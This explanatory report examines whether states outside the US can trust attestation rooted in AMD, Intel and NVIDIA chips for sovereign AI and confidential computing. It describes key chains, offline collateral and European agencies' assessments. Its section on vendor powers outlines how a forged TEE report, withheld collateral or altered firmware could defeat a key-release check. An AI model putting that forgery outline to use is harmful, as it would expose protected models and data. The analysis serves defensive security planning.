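# Do states and firms outside the US accept attestation rooted in American chips for sovereign AI?

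## What is attestation, and whom does a buyer trust when relying on it?

In attestation, a processor signs a report of its hardware and the firmware and software it is running, so that someone remote can check it before trusting the machine with a secret. This matters most when one party owns the data and another runs the computer. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a program has to work on readable data, and whoever administers a server can ordinarily look into its memory while the program runs. A hospital that sends records to a cloud provider therefore has to trust the provider that nobody looks at them.

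Confidential computing means running a workload inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE) and using attestation to check that it really is there. A TEE is a protected area of a processor whose memory the hardware encrypts and shields from the machine's operator. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes three steps. The processor fetches encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, computes on it out of reach of other software, and encrypts the result before writing it back. Early TEEs held a single program or part of one, but clouds are now adopting TEEs that hold a whole virtual machine, a software computer with its own operating system that shares a physical server with others. AMD sells this as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX.

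Software alone could in principle do the same job through fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. According to *Confidential computing* (2025), a brief by Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), this will probably solve the problem in the long term, but current methods are too inefficient for general use. Until they improve, the protection has to come from hardware, and the customer has to trust the hardware's maker.

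How much trust this requires depends on the *trusted computing base* (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the operator's own operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. A TEE removes both from the TCB. ANSSI divides the rest into a user's part, which is the software inside the protected virtual machine, and a manufacturer's part, which is the processor, its memory controller and encryption engine, and the firmware that the vendor writes and signs. A customer can read the source code of its own software, but for the manufacturer's part it relies on the vendor's documentation and outside researchers' work on finding flaws.

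The lowest layer of the manufacturer's part is the *root of trust*, the key and hardware that anyone checking a report must accept without further proof. Every other layer is measured by the one beneath it. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for remote attestation, uses "root of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists.

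It matters to a government who does the vouching. A *sovereign cloud* is a cloud service designed to limit foreign legal, operational or technical control over it. *Sovereign AI* means AI computing and models that a state can run and govern under its own authority. Neither definition specifies where the chips come from, and outside China the chips in AI servers are mostly American. One current example is the Dell PowerEdge XE7745 server in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, part of a guide to running AI models in confidential virtual machines. It has two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and eight NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, the accelerators that do most of the arithmetic in AI. All ten of these chips and the server's network adapters come from American companies. A buyer who follows the guide can replace AMD's processors only with Intel's and, as one would expect of NVIDIA's guide, can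 choose only NVIDIA GPUs.

### The parties to an attestation

Birkholz and colleagues define each role by what it produces and consumes, regardless of who fills it. For an AI server, the roles are usually filled as follows.

| Role | Task | Who usually fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The processor and GPUs, with the virtual machine they protect |
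| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign honestly | AMD or Intel for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPUs |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the values that a machine in good order should report | The chipmakers for firmware and drivers; the workload's author for its own software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the endorsements and reference values | A chipmaker's online service, a security firm, the cloud operator, or the buyer |
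| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | A key service working for the owner of the model or the data |

The cloud operator appears here only as one possible verifier. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator has to launch the machine correctly and keep it available, but nobody needs to trust it with model keys or readable memory. The operator can still switch the server off or refuse to start the workload, and attestation doesn't prevent either.

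One company may hold several roles, and chipmakers usually do. Each endorses its own chips and publishes reference values for its own firmware, and Intel and NVIDIA also run verification services. A buyer who dislikes this concentration can act as the verifier, since any party may check a report and decide which checks to make. But the verifier still needs what Birkholz and colleagues call a trust anchor, a public key that it stores in advance and uses to test signatures. That key typically belongs to the manufacturer. They also describe a narrower arrangement, in which the verifier stores the keys of particular machines and trusts only those machines, rather than everything the manufacturer might vouch for. An owner can also run its own endorser for its devices, but it must first either ask the manufacturer whether the keys are genuine or carry out its own security analysis of the device.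 Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, which "is a choice one makes about another system." Attestation supplies evidence about the trustworthiness of the software on a machine, but the buyer has to choose to believe the manufacturer before any of that evidence arrives.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on the Dell server described above, in a ministry's data centre. The company does not want the ministry's administrators to copy the model, and the ministry does not want the company to read its prompts. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the company builds and signs the software image that will run in the protected virtual machine. It also encrypts the model and stores the decryption key in an on-site key service, with a policy on when to release it. The operator configures the firmware,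 switches the GPUs into confidential mode and starts the virtual machine from the company's image. The model is still encrypted at this point, and the virtual machine cannot read it until the key service releases the key.

The proof starts from a key inside the processor. An AMD chip derives its signing key from secrets unique to that chip and from its firmware version numbers, so each combination of chip and firmware has its own key. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes how an outsider can come to trust that key. AMD keeps a root key for each product line, with a certificate that is valid for 25 years and names Advanced Micro Devices, Santa Clara, California, as its holder. The root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the individual chip. AMD makes each chip certificate on request rather than storing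 it. The request contains only the chip's identifier and its firmware version numbers, which may include versions AMD has not yet released. AMD must therefore be able to work out a chip's public key without communicating with the chip.

Cloud providers that enrol with AMD can also have their servers sign attestation reports with a key derived from a seed that AMD's key service maintains for each provider. *SoK*, a survey of confidential virtual machines by Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), describes this option. It lets the provider move workloads between machines, and the report contains the provider's identifier instead of the chip's.

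Under Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the owner registers every server with Intel at first boot and again after adding or swapping a processor. The server prepares a file that lists its processors and contains its platform keys, encrypted so that Intel can read them. Intel's service uses the file to check that the chips are genuine, then issues a certificate for the platform. When the virtual machine later requests a report, a small protected program on the same server checks that the request came from that server and signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. NVIDIA's GPUs have their own identity keys and certificates.

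The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. Software inside the virtual machine passes the nonce to the processor and the GPUs and collects a signed report from each. The processor's report contains the nonce, the firmware versions and a *measurement* of the virtual machine, which is a hash, or short fingerprint, of what was in its memory at launch. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. Because the nonce is new, nobody can record a report while the machine is in good order and replay it later.

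The verifier then follows the signature up the chain of certificates to the vendor's root, confirms that the vendor has revoked none of them, and compares the firmware versions and the measurement with the values it expects. For the GPUs, the sample result in Intel (2026), the documentation of Intel's verification service, shows that debugging is off, secure boot is on, the nonce matches, and the report's signature is valid. It also shows that the driver and the GPU's firmware agree with reference values that NVIDIA has signed, and that the certificates behind those values get a revocation check too. A single true-or-false field summarizes the result for up to eight GPUs.

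The key service then confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's conclusion before sending the key over a secure channel into the virtual machine, which decrypts the model in protected memory and begins to answer requests. If any check fails, the service does not release the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists the failures that an installer should deliberately cause before going live: an altered software image, a GPU outside confidential mode, and expired *collateral* (the certificates, revocation lists and firmware status data that a verifier needs from the vendor). In each case the workload must not receive its key, so expired collateral prevents a new start just as tampering does.

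The procedure relies on two roots of trust, AMD's and NVIDIA's, and the buyer depends on both because each company can vouch only for its own chips. Intel warns that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. The processor establishes trust in the GPU, and the two exchange keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. An attacker who could defeat the processor's protection would therefore have little need to attack the GPU, and one able to impersonate an NVIDIA GPU would receive the model and the prompts from the protected machine in readable form. A buyer using an Intel processor depends on Intel and NVIDIA in the same way.

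### Which checks need the vendor's online service

A verifier can check attestation signatures and compare hashes on any computer, but it has to fetch the collateral, which it cannot produce itself. The vendors' documents differ on how long a buyer can go without fetching more.

| What the verifier needs | Source | Use without a live connection |
|---|---|---|
| AMD certificate for the chip and its firmware | AMD | Yes; the buyer can fetch it ahead of time, and it lasts seven years |
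| AMD revocation list | AMD | Yes, but a stored copy is only as recent as the last download |
| Intel platform certificate | Intel, after registration | Yes; another computer can carry out the registration for an isolated server |
| Intel firmware status and revocation lists | Intel | Up to 30 days after each download |
| NVIDIA reference values for driver and firmware | NVIDIA | Yes, from a local store |
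| NVIDIA certificate status | NVIDIA | Through NVIDIA's on-premises cache, by agreement |

Intel forbids production systems to fetch collateral at the moment of use. The owner has to run a caching service, for which Intel publishes open-source code. Intel currently sets most of the cached files to expire 30 days after download, so a ministry could keep its servers off the internet and still attest them if somebody brings in fresh files every month.

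NVIDIA offers three arrangements. In the simplest, the buyer sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which compares it with the reference values and returns a signed pass or fail. Intel's verification service works this way by default. It checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service does not respond, Intel issues no result, even for the processor. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a second arrangement, in which the buyer's own machine makes the comparison but still contacts NVIDIA's cloud for the reference values and the revocation status of certificates. To avoid a live connection, a buyer needs Trust Outpost, a cache described in NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. NVIDIA markets it for air-gapped systems and sites with strict data-sovereignty rules, and access requires an agreement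 with the company.

Stored reference values also go out of date. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificate chain is valid until the year 9999, but the certificates for the reference values for its driver and firmware expire in late 2027. New drivers also need new reference values, which only NVIDIA can sign.

Buyers also depend on NVIDIA by contract. Its terms, last modified in September 2026, require a paid licence for commercial use of its confidential computing software. NVIDIA collects attestation data from devices that use its online services, and may collect the internet address and the certificates that uniquely identify a customer's GPU. A company that caches NVIDIA's data to serve its own customers must promptly tell them when NVIDIA revokes any of it. Besides improving reliability, the local arrangements reduce what NVIDIA learns in the ordinary course of business, which is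 useful to a state that regards the size and location of its computing as sensitive.

Caching thus changes how often a buyer must deal with the chipmaker and how much the chipmaker sees. It doesn't change the chipmaker's authority, because the verifier accepts each cached file on the basis of a vendor's signature. Moving the decryption keys to domestic equipment, discussed in a later section, gives the buyer control over the last step of the procedure, but that equipment must still check whether the report can be trusted.

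### What a valid report establishes

When every check passes, the relying party has good grounds to believe that a vendor-certified key signed the report after the verifier sent its nonce, that the chip is running the stated firmware with its protections switched on, and that the software the chip measured has the expected fingerprint. This is much stronger assurance than an operator's promise for a company about to send its model to a data center it has never seen.

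A matching fingerprint shows that the software is what was expected, but that software may still be bad. NVIDIA says confidential computing does not prevent a malicious image, vulnerable code inside the virtual machine or an application that logs its users' data. In the ministry's case, the AI company wrote the image, so a matching fingerprint protects the company's model much better than it protects the ministry's prompts, unless the ministry has examined the image or controls where its output can go. Where software handles a customer's data, NVIDIA suggests source review, third-party audits or reproducible builds (which let an outsider compile the source code and compare fingerprints).

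A measurement also covers only the components included in it. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that on AMD's processors, the launch measurement typically contains only the hash of the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the virtual machine. Engineers have extended it by placing hashes of the operating system's kernel and its start-up files in a table inside that firmware, so a change to any of them alters the measurement. Intel's TDX has four additional registers for recording what happens after launch. A buyer who sees a valid signature but does not check what was measured may have verified very little of the system.

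Eisoldt and colleagues examined the confidential virtual machines of the major public cloud providers and found that all of them keep control over critical parts of the software that the customer must trust, and that some intervene in the attestation procedure itself. For example, the provider often supplies the virtual firmware or the software that measures the later stages of start-up. The customer therefore has to trust the provider as well as the chipmaker, although the technology was meant to make trusting the provider unnecessary. A state that runs its own servers can choose this software itself and so avoid relying on a cloud provider, but it still has to trust its chipmakers, such as AMD, Intel or NVIDIA.

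The vendors also don't claim to protect against physical attacks, in which somebody with access to the server taps its memory or extracts secrets from the chip. NVIDIA also excludes side channels, which leak information through signals such as the timing of operations. The attestation report doesn't establish where the server is, because it identifies a chip, which can be moved, or, in the cloud providers' variant, a provider.

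Attestation also cannot test the manufacturer itself. ANSSI's list of possible attackers includes anyone in the manufacturer's supply chain who could copy the private keys in the hardware, and anyone with the power to coerce suppliers. It notes that confidential computing assumes there are no such attackers, even at the state level. Because only the signature ties a report to a real chip, a verifier would accept a false report signed with a copied key.

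## What could the US government or a US chipmaker do through a root of trust abroad?

Whoever controls a chipmaker's root key can certify a TEE that does not exist, revoke or withhold collateral, collect data about deployed chips, and sign altered firmware. The US government has no publicly known key in this system, so it would have to order or persuade the chipmaker to act, or steal the keys. How much a customer should worry about each of these actions depends on who else would have to help and whether the customer could notice.

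### Certifying a false TEE

A false TEE is an ordinary program that holds a signing key for which the vendor has issued a valid certificate. The vendor could invent a chip identifier and certify a key for it, or copy the key of a real chip. Neither should require access to the customer's hardware, since AMD can already work out a chip's public key without communicating with it, and Intel receives each platform's keys at registration. The program then signs a report containing the verifier's nonce and whatever firmware version and measurement the verifier expects. Every check passes, and the key service sends its decryption key over a secure channel to the attacker's program.

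Getting the false report to the key service in place of a real one is harder, and a chipmaker cannot do it from its headquarters. Somebody has to either control the host and start the workload on the wrong machine, or control the network and redirect the connection. A similar attack took place on the web in 2011, when an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, obtained a false certificate for Google's domains, and somebody used it to spy on Gmail users in Iran. The attack also required those users' connections to pass through a machine the attacker controlled. It was discovered because Google's Chrome browser carried a list of Google's real keys and rejected the false one.

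A buyer of AI servers can keep a similar list. ANSSI notes that attestation reports include an identifier that the manufacturer assigns to each chip. A ministry that has recorded the identifiers of its own processors can therefore reject a report with an invented one. The list doesn't help if the vendor has copied a listed processor's key. The ministry might then have only indirect clues, such as two machines reporting the same identifier. A cloud customer is worse off, because the provider moves workloads between machines, and on AMD's processors the report may identify only the provider.

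NVIDIA could likewise certify a false GPU, but the operator or somebody with access to the hardware would have to help attach it to the server that runs the protected virtual machine.

### Revoking or withholding collateral

A vendor can withdraw support for attestation without anyone else's help. It can add a certificate to its revocation list, decline to certify a new server, leave the reference values for a new driver unsigned, or end the agreement behind NVIDIA's on-premises cache. The customer will notice, because the key service will stop releasing keys.

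How soon this happens depends on the vendor and the owner's preparations. Intel's cached files expire within a month, while AMD's chip certificates last for years, and a cautious owner could fetch several in advance for firmware AMD has not yet released. An owner that relies on a stored revocation list would not see that AMD had revoked one of these certificates, but it would also miss revocations made for good security reasons. A workload that already has its key can keep running until it restarts or must attest again.

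If a vendor withholds attestation collateral, the chip keeps computing, but relying parties can no longer verify its attestation against current collateral. NVIDIA denies that its products contain kill switches, but a vendor does not need one to disrupt a deployment this way. The damage depends on who requires the attestation. A ministry that runs its own model and key service can change its key release policy to accept expired collateral, though this weakens security somewhat. If an American AI company requires attestation to protect its model, the ministry cannot change the policy, because the company holds the decryption key.

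### Collecting data about deployed chips

Chipmakers collect data in the ordinary course of attestation, through certificate requests, server registrations and online checks. From enough of these records a company could estimate how many chips a customer has, roughly where they are and when it adds more. It could not read prompts or model weights this way. (NVIDIA's optional Fleet Intelligence software, which a later section covers, reports more.)

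Only the customer has to cooperate, by using the online services. It can see its own outgoing connections and cut most of them with a local cache, but it cannot see what the vendor does with the data or whether a government has asked for a copy. A vendor whose records show which identifiers belong to which ministry can also revoke that ministry's certificates without affecting other customers.

### Signing altered firmware

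Altered firmware compromises the customer's own machine, whereas a false certificate lets an attacker imitate a machine somewhere else. A modified version of the vendor's firmware could expose the memory of a protected virtual machine while still reporting no problem. If the vendor kept the old version number, an AMD chip would derive the same signing key as before, because the key depends on the version number and not on the firmware's contents.

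Someone has to install a malicious update, but that person need not know it is malicious. Owners expect security updates from the vendor, usually through the server's manufacturer, and have good reason to apply them. ANSSI observes that attackers and researchers have regularly bypassed these protections over the past ten years, and it wants providers to be ready to deploy firmware fixes as soon as they appear. An owner that refuses every update to avoid a malicious one remains exposed to the known vulnerabilities that the legitimate updates would fix.

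An owner that handles its own updates has some chance of noticing altered firmware, because it can compare its file with the copies other buyers received. To avoid a mismatch, the vendor would have to send the altered file to everyone, including researchers who might take it apart. A cloud customer can't make this comparison because it never sees the file. The attacker also needs a way to get the data out. On an isolated network, altered firmware could break the protection, but an insider would still have to collect the exposed data.

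### Who runs the machine and who signs for it

These powers combine differently for different operators. A US-linked operator here means an American company, its foreign subsidiary, or a local firm that depends on an American company to run its cloud.

| Operator | Root of trust | Using a false report | Withdrawing support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | US | The attacker must also redirect traffic or break into the host | New starts fail once collateral runs out |
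| US-linked | US | The US government can press both the chipmaker and the operator | Collateral and the service itself can both stop |
| Domestic | Non-US | The US government needs the foreign signer's help or a stolen key | There is no US collateral to withhold |
| US-linked | Non-US | The US government needs the foreign signer's help or a stolen key | The operator can shut the service, but collateral remains available |

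Suppose first that a ministry runs its own servers with American chips and keeps its key service on the same site. If the key service accepts requests only from the local network, a forged report produced in another country cannot reach it, so a forged key alone gives an attacker very little. The ministry's main risks are altered firmware, which its own staff might install, and withdrawal.

If the cloud operator is also US-linked, attestation would add little protection against the US government. Confidential computing is usually promised to remove the need to trust the cloud provider, but ANSSI says this holds only if the provider does not collude with the manufacturer. A government with jurisdiction over both companies could order them to work together. The operator would start the workload on an unprotected machine, and the customer would still receive a valid report, signed with a key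 certified by the chipmaker. Attestation would still be useful against a rogue administrator or an operator acting alone.

If the operator has US links but the root of trust is not American, attestation works as its designers intended. The US government could order the operator to stop the service or copy its encrypted memory, but it could not produce a convincing attestation report without the foreign signer. The customer's data would be safer than with an American root, but the service would be just as easy to shut down.

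If a domestic operator uses a non-US root, the United States has none of the four powers over it. The company that signs has them instead, as does any government that can pressure that company. The arrangements in both non-US rows are largely hypothetical for AI servers outside China. A server that combines a non-US processor with NVIDIA GPUs does not count as having a non-US root, because the buyer still depends on NVIDIA's root.

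So a false attestation report is most dangerous where the attacker also has the operator's help. Withdrawal does harm wherever the root of trust is American, even in a building that the customer owns and guards.

### Withdrawal in practice

Two events have made governments outside the US take withdrawal seriously. In both, American companies ended access to services they ran themselves. Neither event involved attestation or a chipmaker revoking a certificate.

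In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in the Netherlands. That May, Quell (2025), in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, reported for the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff, and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft (2025) disputed the impression this left, telling Danish media that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Both accounts have Khan losing access after the sanctions, and both are consistent with the rest of the court keeping its service. Microsoft's statement does not make clear who switched the account off.

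Quell (2026), reporting with Matthew Lee in *'Piece by piece'*, writes that the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC as a whole on October 9, 2026. The sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies, which have six months to wind down their business with it. A sanctioned body that ran its own servers would still need certificates and firmware from American chipmakers, and supplying those might well count as business that has to end.

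The other event was larger and much faster. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, cited national security authorities and gave no specific details of the concern. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

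Anthropic believed the government was worried about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find too. It also objected that the order did not follow a transparent statutory process, but it complied. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

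*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, draws a lesson for the cloud rules that the European Commission had proposed nine days earlier. It argues that requiring European ownership, European staff or the highest sovereignty certificate would not have preserved access to the two models, because the company that made them controlled them. The argument applies fairly well to attestation, because a European-owned operator with European staff still depends on whoever signs the collateral. However, Anthropic's customers lost the models the same day, whereas a ministry with cached collateral and running workloads would have had days or weeks to react.

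A company can also withdraw service on its own initiative. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing press allegations about the Israeli military. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees that Microsoft is a company, "not a government or a country", and decides what to offer its customers. Even a customer who approves of that decision may conclude that an American vendor could withdraw its service without an order from Washington.

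### Secret cooperation and its limits

Unlike withdrawal, which is visible, false certificates and altered firmware are useful only if the customer does not find out, so the relevant precedents are vendors who cooperated secretly. The best-known is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 and used it to sell weakened machines so that American and German agencies could read the messages sent on them. More than a hundred governments were customers over the years, and Swiss neutrality was part of the appeal. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, the CIA stayed until 2018, and journalists published the full story only in 2020. Some customers had become suspicious long before then, and Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen in 1992. But buyers could confirm that a machine encrypted messages far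 more easily than they could show that its design had been weakened. The nearest equivalent in a modern server is altered firmware. The case is also a reason not to assume that a non-US root of trust is free of American influence.

US law gives the government several ways to compel a company's help, though Congress wrote none of them with attestation in mind. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud providers that receive a valid order to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. An operator that holds only encrypted data could hand over only encrypted data. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 expanded a programme under which the government directs companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. It extended the programme to service providers with access to equipment that carries or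 stores communications, which describes many data centre operators. A company that receives a directive must provide the help the collection needs and keep the collection secret. No public ruling settles whether that help could include signing a false certificate or altered firmware. The 2024 law extended the programme only to April 2026, so whether it continues depends on Congress.

Vendors reply that cooperating with the US government would ruin them. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Charlie Maynard, a British member of parliament, objected that the US government has more leverage over Microsoft than anyone else does. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, answered that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not have a business for long. He had already told the committee that Microsoft was prepared to defend its government customers in American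 courts. The company had made a similar promise to Europe the year before, as Chan (2025) reported in *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders to halt cloud*.

A chipmaker has a stronger commercial reason to resist forgery than to resist withdrawal. One AMD root key covers a whole product line, so proof of a single deliberate forgery would give every buyer of that line a reason to doubt its attestation reports. Apple had a comparable interest in 2016, when an American court ordered it to write and sign software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order in court. The government then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so there was no binding ruling on whether the government can compel a company to sign. Companies have less room to resist an export-control order in this way. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons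 to keep its models running and said publicly that the order was wrong, but it obeyed within hours.

No public record shows AMD, Intel or NVIDIA knowingly certifying a false TEE for any government. This is decent evidence against widespread forgery, since each false report creates another chance for somebody to find a duplicated or non-existent chip. It is much weaker evidence against a single operation on one valuable target, where the victim would hold a report that passes every test. An attacker also doesn't always need the vendor's help. ANSSI notes that hardware attacks and weak cryptography have already undermined the secrets and signatures that attestation depends on, and a later section covers physical attacks. A customer that stores every report with its certificates could at least examine them if an attestation key later came under suspicion.

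## What have European security agencies concluded?

The French cybersecurity agency and Germany's data protection authorities recommend confidential computing as an additional safeguard, but they warn customers not to rely on it to protect data from the cloud provider. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre has more confidence in it. Germany's health system depends on it most heavily, because its rules require the use of trusted execution environments to prevent the companies that run patient-record systems from reading the records.

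### ANSSI's four attackers

In its position paper of October 17, 2025, ANSSI asks customers to decide first whom they want to keep out, and describes four possible attackers.

A tenant is another customer whose workload shares the server. Ordinary virtual machines should already keep tenants apart, and a confidential virtual machine makes flaws in that separation harder to exploit. An administrator manages the server, and could be a dishonest employee who alters a workload before it starts or reads its memory while it runs. Confidential computing is mainly meant to stop such an administrator, and no other hardware protection on the market does. A physical attacker can reach the server, read its memory directly and tamper with the signals between its components. ANSSI's example is a malicious cloud provider, so a provider acting as a company counts as a physical attacker, not just an administrator.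 The fourth attacker is the manufacturer, or anyone who can copy its keys or coerce it.

The chip vendors' security targets exclude physical attackers and manufacturers, so the vendors don't promise to protect a customer from a targeted attack by its provider. ANSSI tells customers who fear such an attack to move to a provider they trust or run their own hardware behind physical security. It offers no comparable remedy for a hostile manufacturer, and says only that anyone handling highly sensitive data must consider how far to trust the whole supply chain.

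More surprisingly, ANSSI also doubts the protection against administrators, which vendors do claim to provide. It calls confidential computing "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. One reason is that attestation has to cover everything that runs inside the TEE, and no large cloud lets a customer check all of it for a confidential virtual machine. Another is that the protected software still has to interact with a hostile host, and an operating system written for an ordinary computer does not check whether a device is sending it malicious data. Researchers have changed what a protected virtual machine does by injecting unexpected interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle something else. They have also made protected programs run one instruction at a time and inferred secrets from the pattern.

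Customers often weaken the protection further by using the provider's other services. If the provider's database, key management or monitoring software handles the data, the customer has to trust the provider's whole environment and loses most of the benefit. Some providers sell "confidential services" that they say run inside TEEs. ANSSI advises customers to treat these with the same caution as the ordinary versions, because the provider controls them and customers cannot meaningfully attest them.

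ANSSI therefore concludes that confidential computing does not by itself meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud 3.2, the part of France's cloud certification that covers protection against non-European law. It still advises customers to use confidential virtual machines wherever available, preferably from a provider they already trust or on dedicated hardware. In those settings the technology limits what an intruder or a single dishonest employee can do. Dedicated hardware also makes full attestation possible, because the owner can choose its own firmware and have each stage of start-up check the next. This takes expert engineering, and ANSSI says the software that ties attestation to the release of keys is still immature.

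### The state of Common Criteria evaluation

Governments that buy smart cards or encryption equipment usually look for a Common Criteria certificate. Common Criteria is an international standard under which approved laboratories test security products, often against a *protection profile*, which sets out what a type of product must withstand. ANSSI has certified several TEEs this way, but none supported secure remote execution, which means running code on a distant machine and proving what is running there.

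In October 2025, no Common Criteria profile covered secure remote execution, and none of the AMD, Intel and Arm platforms that ANSSI discusses had undergone a Common Criteria evaluation. Standards bodies have since made progress on terminology. DIN's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute, lists a draft international standard on confidential computing concepts, open for public comment until September 3, 2026. A standard of this kind can define terms, but laboratories cannot certify processors against it.

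A profile would help most with the dispute about administrators. It would have to state which attacks a processor must resist, and a laboratory could then test the manufacturer's claims with better access to the design than outside researchers usually have. It would help much less with concerns about the manufacturer itself, because a certificate for a well-designed chip does not limit what the manufacturer later signs with its root key.

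### What customers could not verify at the large clouds

In early 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues had already examined five services from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which then held 31, 20 and 12 per cent of the market. For each service, they traced how a customer sets up a protected machine, obtains a report and checks it. They asked which key signs the report, which components it covers, and whether an outsider can reproduce its fingerprints from published source code. If the code is secret, the customer can only compare the fingerprints with values the provider supplies.

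Their test was easier to pass than ANSSI's because they trusted the chipmaker completely and ignored side channels. They left out Amazon's Nitro Enclaves because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider, so nobody could remove it from the trusted parties.

| Service | What the customer could check | What the customer had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machine (AMD) | The operating system, by way of Microsoft's software | Closed-source firmware and a closed-source layer between the machine and the processor |
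| Azure containers (AMD) | A fingerprint of the rules on which programs may run | The closed-source virtual machine that enforces those rules |
| Amazon virtual machine (AMD) | The virtual firmware, from published source code | The operating system, which the report does not cover |
| Google virtual machine (AMD) | That the firmware matches Google's stated value | The closed-source firmware and the operating system |
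| Google virtual machine (Intel) | The firmware against Google's value, and later stages of start-up | The closed-source firmware, which records those later stages |

On Azure's virtual machines, the customer's software cannot request a report directly from the processor. Microsoft's intermediate layer requests one when the machine starts and stores it. The customer therefore cannot put a new nonce into the report, the usual defence against replayed reports. Microsoft's optional verification service accepts a nonce but adds it only to its own result.

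Amazon did best on firmware, but an Amazon tool modifies every operating system image before launch. Customers cannot export the modified image, so they could not calculate its fingerprint even if the report included one. Only Google's Intel service produced measurements detailed enough to tell one customer's machine from another. With the other four services, someone could substitute a tampered machine without the customer noticing.

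Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that all five services are, strictly speaking, superfluous, because customers still have to trust the provider. That seems too harsh. It follows if customers only want to exclude the provider as a company, but secret firmware from Google can still hinder an intruder or a lone administrator who cannot change it. ANSSI's judgement that confidential virtual machines are a net benefit in most cases fits the evidence better.

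Four of the nine researchers worked for a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, which sells a competing cloud, and the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, paid for part of the work. A refereed version, *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues, 2026), reached the same conclusion, and ANSSI found the same gaps. The details may have changed since early 2025, when Microsoft was already developing an open-source replacement for its intermediate layer.

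### Patient records in Germany

Since January 15, 2025, German health insurers have created an electronic record for everyone with statutory insurance who did not object. gematik is the agency that writes the technical standards for Germany's digital health network and approves the products that connect to it. Its *Fachkonzept elektronische Patientenakte für alle* (2025) sets out how the electronic records should work. The agency requires record systems to process patients' data in a *vertrauenswürdige Ausführungsumgebung* (VAU), literally a "trusted execution environment". gematik's *PrETTI2 Projektdokumentation* (2024), written with IBM, describes the VAU as a concrete implementation of confidential computing.

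An earlier version of the record depended much less on the VAU. Equipment at the doctor's practice, or the patient's own device, encrypted each document before sending it, and the VAU handled only metadata such as the document's category. gematik says it added this encryption because the VAU was a new idea and it wanted to be certain that the operator could not read the documents. But the encryption also prevented the server from searching or processing them. The new system drops this encryption and lets the VAU work on readable documents, which gematik justifies by saying that the VAU has improved and is now widely accepted. Germany thus removed an existing protection because it had a TEE, whereas ANSSI recommends adding a TEE to other protections.

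gematik lists seven properties that a VAU must have. It must keep the operator away from readable data and keep each patient's processing separate from everyone else's. Data must not leak even if somebody has physical access to the hardware. Patients and doctors must connect through an encrypted channel that ends inside the VAU, which Kurtze (2025) describes as a second layer of encryption within the ordinary secure web connection. Before the VAU stores anything outside itself, it must encrypt it with a key specific to the patient. The other two properties concern the keys and the detection of tampering, and in practice they make a *hardware security module* (HSM) the verifier. An HSM is a hardened device that stores keys and uses them only under set conditions.

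The supplier and gematik together register the approved software and hardware with the HSM. Whenever a VAU starts, the HSM checks its attestation and releases the keys only if both the software and the hardware are registered. If an operator's employee altered the software, the machine could not decrypt anything. However, ANSSI wrote that same autumn that no available HSM could directly verify a confidential virtual machine's attestation. German suppliers may have built this check specially, or built it for Intel's older SGX technology, which protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines.

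The requirement for protection against physical access goes beyond what the chip vendors promise, so a supplier that buys a processor with a TEE must still add technical measures of its own. An independent assessor must then report that the finished system has all seven properties.

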